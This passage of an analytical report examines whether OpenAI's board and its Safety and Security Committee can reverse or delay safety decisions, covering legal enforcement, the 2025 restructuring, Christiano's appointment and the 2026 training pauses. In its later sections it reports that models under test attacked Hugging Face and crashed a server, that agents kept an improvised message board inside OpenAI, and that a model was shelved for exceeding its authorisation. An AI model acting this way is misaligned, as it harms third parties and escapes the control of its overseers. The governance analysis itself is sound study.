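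The directors can also make a reversal public. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt's paper *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026), whose abstract LexBlog published, argues that a company's structure can't prevent governance failures but can make them visible and costly, so that outsiders can respond. A chief executive who ignored a published reversal would have to explain himself to regulators and customers as well as his board. It seems realistic to hope that the right could work this way, but that depends on directors being willing to publish, and their predecessors said very little when they had the chance.

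Goldblatt is gloomier about OpenAI. He thinks its structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers", because commercial pressure can build up without ever reaching a formal checkpoint and an executive can bypass the process. His main evidence is a dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense, while OpenAI, which has the more elaborate structure, did not visibly do so. He attributes the difference to their leaders' conviction. A comparison of two companies can't establish that, and resisting a government is different from obeying one's own board. But if he is right about leaders, the board's right to reverse safety decisions would work best under a chief executive whose decisions rarely needed reversing.

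### Whether the law would support the board

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy, so it gives the reversal right no special legal force. The right's legal support comes from the board's general control of the company. Aprill and colleagues show that this control was thorough on paper, and they compare it to wearing a belt and suspenders because OpenAI even followed guidance on protecting a charity's purposes that did not strictly apply to it. They nevertheless conclude that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and Silicon Valley that he seemed to be in charge, "and not the board".

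They wrote within weeks of the crisis and relied on press reports for what had happened inside OpenAI. Their conclusion also goes a little further than the evidence. Altman's return after his dismissal shows that he was very hard to replace, but not that he could have ignored a board instruction about a particular model.

Their account of who could enforce the charity's purposes is more useful, but not very encouraging. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, can make sure that directors perform their duties, but the state is "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits. California's attorney general may be able to protect charitable assets in California, though Delaware alone governs the board's internal affairs. The federal tax authority is concerned with whether a charity has a valid purpose, and much less with which one. Regulators are also short of money.

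Directors might sue to protect the charity, but Delaware lets only a charity's members sue on its behalf. Those members are often its directors, in which case a director forced out by the others could also lose the right to sue. Aprill and colleagues think that former directors may still be able to bring a claim, but doubt that the directors who left in 2023 would be willing to.

Most of these remedies target directors who neglect the charity rather than a chief executive who disobeys the board, but they could still help indirectly. If directors expected an attorney general to ask why they gave way over a dangerous model, yielding would have a downside for them. In the invented game, a penalty of 10 for yielding lowers the chance of success they need from two thirds to one third. An outside auditor who reported whether staff had followed the board's order would also make quiet resistance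 harder to hide.

The attorneys general had much more leverage in 2025, when they could still block OpenAI's restructuring. In the interview *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, Rose Chan Loui, who wrote with Aprill, welcomed the words of OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit would stay in control but asked, "what's going to back that up?" The attorneys general could demand an answer while the restructuring needed their consent, but they have no such opportunity with an ordinary product launch unless a law or a binding agreement provides one.

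Legislators could back the board's right to reverse safety decisions with law. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen devote a section to a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. OpenAI already has such a committee, but a chief executive would find it harder to change a law requiring one than a company policy. California's frontier AI law might already help if the state treated the reversal right as part of the procedures OpenAI has published under that law. The state, as well as the directors, could then act if the chief executive defied the board, but nobody appears to have tested this.

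## The board since 2023 and its record of using its powers

OpenAI's directors can probably stop a release more easily now than in December 2023, because a committee of them has the authority to do so without a vote of the full board. Dismissing Altman takes more votes than it did just after the crisis, and he now runs a separate company with its own board. The committee's chair testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for at least two delays. The full board is not publicly known to have reversed any of Altman's safety decisions.

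### A larger board, with Altman on it

OpenAI put Altman back on the board in March 2024, after a few months in which he had no vote. Three others joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

By early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed much of OpenAI's restructuring. Bret Taylor was still chairman. Larry Summers and Simo had left, and five people had joined since March 2024:

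- Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor
- David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank
- Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the eleventh director on 9 September. Of the four who dismissed Altman in 2023, only Adam D'Angelo remains.

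| Date | Directors | Votes for a majority | Directors other than Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal, November 2023 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| After the settlement | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| March 2024 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 6 | 10 |

In November 2023 Brockman was loyal to Altman, so all four of the other directors had to vote for Altman's removal. Today the board could remove Altman even if four of the other ten directors sided with him. But six directors would have to agree to act, two more than in 2023, and if they worried about leaks as much as the 2023 directors did, they would have two more people to worry about.

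These figures are based on a simple majority being enough. David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, concluded that it was, but only for the period before October 2025. The trade-news item that relayed his conclusion also reported that OpenAI had changed its bylaws that year, so the threshold may now be higher. A two-thirds rule, for example, would require eight votes out of eleven.

Not For Private Gain also raises concerns about the directors' outside work, counting six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer, and so are the banks that Vélez and Vince run. These ties make the board less detached from the business than the old board, which had its own problems. They are not evidence that anyone would vote badly, and the head of a large bank presumably does not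 need OpenAI's favour.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began as an advisory body with Altman on it. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May 2024 that the board had formed it to make recommendations "to the full Board" on critical safety and security decisions. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. The other five members were OpenAI technical staff, including Jakub Pachocki and Aleksander Mądry, who had resigned in protest when the old board dismissed Altman. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company whose safety they were to examine. Nakasone joined in June.

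The committee's first job was to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards over 90 days. An advisory group full of insiders made sense for this task because they knew how the systems worked. But it would have been a poor check on the chief executive, who could vote on the advice as a committee member and again as a director.

OpenAI changed its safety committee in September 2024. Altman left the committee, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. Kolter took over as chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. In its post on the change, OpenAI also gave the committee authority to delay releases. The Decoder reported that senior management was to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.

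OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee's four directors could delay a launch alone or would have to win a board vote that included Altman. The formal answer should be in a resolution that the directors adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement, but OpenAI has not published it. The resolution was a unanimous written consent, which every director has to sign. Altman had been a director again since March, so he must have signed the resolution that gave the committee authority to delay launches.

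The Verge compared the new committee to Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that can overrule some of Meta's decisions about posts, and noted that none of the Oversight Board's members are Meta directors. The SSC's members are all OpenAI directors, so they are less independent of the company than Meta's panel is, but they also have legal powers that an outside panel lacks.

### The restructuring of October 2025

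In late October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26 percent stake in the new company, then worth about $130 billion.

OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI dropped that idea after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to. Their offices then spent months negotiating conditions for the new plan.

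The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and "the power and authority", without "sole", to remove them. Delaware's announcement has the same difference in wording. It may be loose drafting, or it may leave room for other shareholders to remove a director in some circumstances, though only the Foundation could choose the replacement. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares, although it would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

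Altman is now an officer of OpenAI Group, so under ordinary Delaware corporate law that company's board hires and dismisses him. When Not For Private Gain published its list, all the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano is a non-voting observer there. Nine people, including Altman, are therefore directors of both.

Because the two boards overlap so much, the Foundation's power to replace OpenAI Group's directors is mostly a power of the same people to replace themselves. It could still decide a close vote. If Kolter, Christiano and four of the nine shared directors wanted to dismiss Altman, they would have a majority at the Foundation, with six of eleven votes, but only four of nine at OpenAI Group, where the motion would fail. They could use the Foundation's power to remove OpenAI Group directors who opposed them, and the remaining directors could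 then dismiss him. This again assumes that a simple majority is enough at each step.

The restructuring also requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. On other issues, Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation balance the two.

This distinction could matter a lot if the events of 2023 were repeated. The directors dismissed Altman that year over his candour and, by OpenAI's account, not over product safety. If OpenAI Group's board faced the same complaint today, it could probably treat it as a personnel matter and weigh the cost to investors. The Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission on every subject, but nine of the eleven also sit on the Group's board and would have to keep the two roles separate. To address this, California made OpenAI promise annual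 training for directors who serve on both boards.

### What the attorneys general required of the committee

California and Delaware both wanted the SSC to stay with the nonprofit, and OpenAI agreed to the following terms:

- The SSC may require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- OpenAI Group and the Foundation would sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
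- The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board. He may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and receives the information that its directors receive.
- OpenAI Group has to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- The Foundation has to warn California before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority.

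The approval right is potentially the biggest change. Delaware's press announcement does not mention it, but Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's agreements with both states for it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board can only reverse a launch that Leadership has already approved. If the company needs the SSC's approval first, the model in the earlier example, due to launch on a Tuesday against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, could not be released until the committee had approved it.

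Depending on what "effective" means, the committee could have to approve each major launch or only get a chance to object. California described the right as consistent with OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, which suggests that the committee was already approving launches in some form. The attorney general was to receive a copy of the contract, but OpenAI hasn't made it public or explained which decisions count as safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that the term covers everything the SSC itself decides, but this does little to clarify what OpenAI has to bring to the SSC.

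The terms also remove most of the doubt about whether the SSC can halt a release without the full board. California's memorandum describes this as a power the committee itself already "has". With Christiano, the committee presumably has five members, so three directors could stop a launch if it decides by majority. Altman has no vote on the committee. Reversing its decision would take six of the full board's eleven votes. The full board granted the committee's authority and could still narrow it, but California would be notified first.

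These promises are harder to drop than the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's own policy. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute about it. If Altman ignored an order from the SSC to halt a release, California would have a good argument that OpenAI had broken its agreement. This partly answers Rose Chan Loui's question about what would back up the promise of nonprofit control. The attorney general still has no say over whether a particular model is safe, and would have little to enforce if the committee gave no order.

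The memorandum's terms are weaker on information. Kolter receives what OpenAI Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety. If executives did not tell those directors about a problem, he would not be told under the memorandum either, and he would have to know enough to ask about it.

These powers also fit releases better than training. The strongest measure the two attorneys general named is halting a release. The SSC also oversees development, and pausing training would be a natural safety measure, so the committee can probably order a pause, but nobody spelled this out. OpenAI's worst incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by models it was testing, happened before there was any release to halt.

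### Paul Christiano joins the board

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment to its board and to the SSC on 9 September 2026. He remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is to recuse himself from all model evaluations and from matters involving OpenAI.

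Christiano's appointment is relevant to another of the attorneys general's conditions, which required at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, to be off OpenAI Group's board within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain had complained days before the appointment that OpenAI had not named the second director. Christiano fits Delaware's wording because he only observes OpenAI Group's meetings. California's wording is less clear, because it calls for one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano would not count. California seems unlikely to insist on this, since a newcomer with no seat on the company's board serves the purpose at least as well.

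In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) was modest about the SSC's powers. He wrote that the committee had "an important and challenging role in overseeing risk management at OpenAI" and that he hoped to provide expertise and assistance. He did not claim that it could veto a model. He also wrote that AI developers can improve their safety measures, including by slowing development, but he did not say that the SSC could make OpenAI do so.

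*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report relaying TechCrunch, said the committee has the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra, but the Preparedness Framework gives "all final decisions" to Leadership. Both could be roughly right if Leadership decides and the committee can then refuse approval. However, the framework predates the restructuring, and OpenAI had not updated it to explain how the two roles fit together.

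Christiano made much stronger claims about the danger. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. By the last section's reasoning, a director who believes this should be willing to confront a chief executive even with fairly poor odds of winning, because yielding looks so dangerous to him. Christiano has only one of the committee's five votes, but he also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the issue.

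### The two delays that Kolter described

Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. Field and Lopatto reported the same two requests in The Verge. Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

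This is the only public evidence that the SSC changed what OpenAI did, and it is fairly good. Kolter was under oath, and if he had invented the requests, OpenAI's records would presumably show it. He had some reason to make his committee sound effective, since Musk was arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. But his hedged wording, "sort of formally," suggests he wasn't trying to impress the jury.

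The public has not learned, from the testimony or elsewhere, which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The reasons may have had nothing to do with catastrophe. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that come up with widely used AI systems, and the article gave a chatbot that harms people's mental health as one example.

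It is also uncertain whether either request reversed a decision. The committee overruled Leadership if Leadership had already approved the launch, but only influenced the decision if Leadership was still making it. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee normally acts before a launch, when it can do the most good.

Kolter's testimony weakens a common criticism. When the restructuring was announced, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since nothing showed that it had ever made the company follow its values. Kolter's account of the two delays is some evidence that it has. Weissman was right at the time unless one of the delays had already happened without the board disclosing it.

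One possible candidate is OpenAI's open-weight model, whose weights anyone could download. Altman postponed its release in July 2025, a week before the planned date, because the team needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, explained that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model after release. A careful committee or a careful research team would have had good reason to ask for more time, but Altman attributed the delay to the team.

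### The pauses of 2026 and the shelved model

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its most powerful models several times between August and September 2026. These were its most important safety decisions since the restructuring, and the SSC's part in them is mostly unknown.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. It presented this as required by the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the new security work had come at "great cost", and that the new controls would add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training. Even so, OpenAI was pausing some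 work, not stopping, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

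| Decision | How it became public | The SSC's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Two delays of unnamed models, by May 2026 | Kolter's testimony | It formally requested them |
| Open-weight model postponed, July 2025 | Altman's announcement | Unknown |
| Astra's development slowed, August 2026 | OpenAI's announcement, citing its framework | Unknown |
| Training paused for two weeks, August 2026 | OpenAI's announcement | Unknown |
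| Wider pause, September 2026 | OpenAI's report on an incident | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | A press report | Unknown |

OpenAI does not appear to have credited the SSC with any of the pauses or with shelving the model. It didn't clearly credit particular executives either, and mostly announced the pauses in its own name. The most likely explanation is that executives made the decisions, because Leadership decides by default under the framework and the August announcement followed the framework's terms. The SSC may have asked for the pauses, approved them, or heard about them afterwards.

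Executives also had their own reasons to be careful by then. OpenAI's models had attacked another company, the White House was following Astra closely enough for an official to comment on the delay, and a second such incident would have been very bad for business. A board has little to reverse when its chief executive has already chosen to slow down. The decisions are to OpenAI's credit, but they don't show whether the directors could have forced them on an unwilling Altman.

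The committee's silence about Astra's release in early September may be more telling than its silence about the pauses. If it has the approval right that California described, it must have approved the release or chosen not to block it. Either would have been a real judgement about the first model that OpenAI rated critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI could have strengthened its case for the release by publishing what the committee reviewed.

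More is known about the Hugging Face attack, after which OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. In the weeks before the attack, staff had several chances to stop the tests. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee heard about any of this, and OpenAI has not answered publicly. TechCrunch reported in September that Kolter had not commented on the incidents either.

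It would be harsh to blame the committee for not reversing these decisions, which were everyday technical judgements by employees. OpenAI itself took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack. Agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI since 12 May, the day Kolter told the jury about the committee's two delays, and he almost certainly did not know about it at the time.

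### Agreement, quiet influence or inactivity

Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model in May and launches it in June. Altman may have decided on the delay himself, with the committee's agreement. Kolter may have asked for another round of tests and got them without an argument. Or the engineers may have been running late, and the committee may have barely looked at the model. An outsider couldn't tell these cases apart, and none of them would appear on a list of reversals.

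If delays rarely become public, the absence of known delays is only weak evidence that a board committee is inactive. Suppose, hypothetically, that a committee is equally likely to be active or inactive, and that an active one delays two models, with each delay having a 10 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that both stay secret is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. An inactive committee has no delays to reveal, so an observer who knows of none should raise the probability of inactivity from 50 percent to only about 55 percent. If delays nearly always became public, the absence of known delays would be strong evidence of inactivity. OpenAI's two formal requests seem to have become widely known only because somebody sued the company and called Kolter to testify.

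His testimony makes it hard to believe that the committee has been completely inactive, and it fits quiet influence best. A committee that keeps asking for more data can delay a launch without giving an order or making the executives who comply lose face. That may well be a better way to run a company than a series of public reversals. The committee's formal power could also have a good deal of influence even when it isn't used, since people tend to answer questions promptly when the person asking can stop their launch.

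The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI's executives may respect the committee, or they may have expected to lose if they resisted. It may also be that the committee has never asked for a major sacrifice. Holding a model for two more weeks of tests would annoy Altman much less than cancelling the year's main product, and Kolter did not describe any request like a cancellation.

Some evidence also suggests that the committee does too little. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Asked at Musk's trial whether the nonprofit had staff doing safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and described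 OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so it would be unfair to read too much into his answer. But he chairs both boards, and this is a surprising way for him to describe a body whose most important job is to check OpenAI Group's safety decisions.

The directors could fix the staffing problem without anyone's permission, because the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what support it reasonably needs from OpenAI Group. With a few full-time technical staff, five part-time directors could read test results for themselves and would depend much less on management's briefings. Christiano's appointment helps for the same reason, but he is only one expert and also has a government job, which limits how much he can read.

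OpenAI Group must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to include when and how the committee had required safety measures or delayed a release, and what OpenAI had told the committee before the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum with California does not require that much detail.
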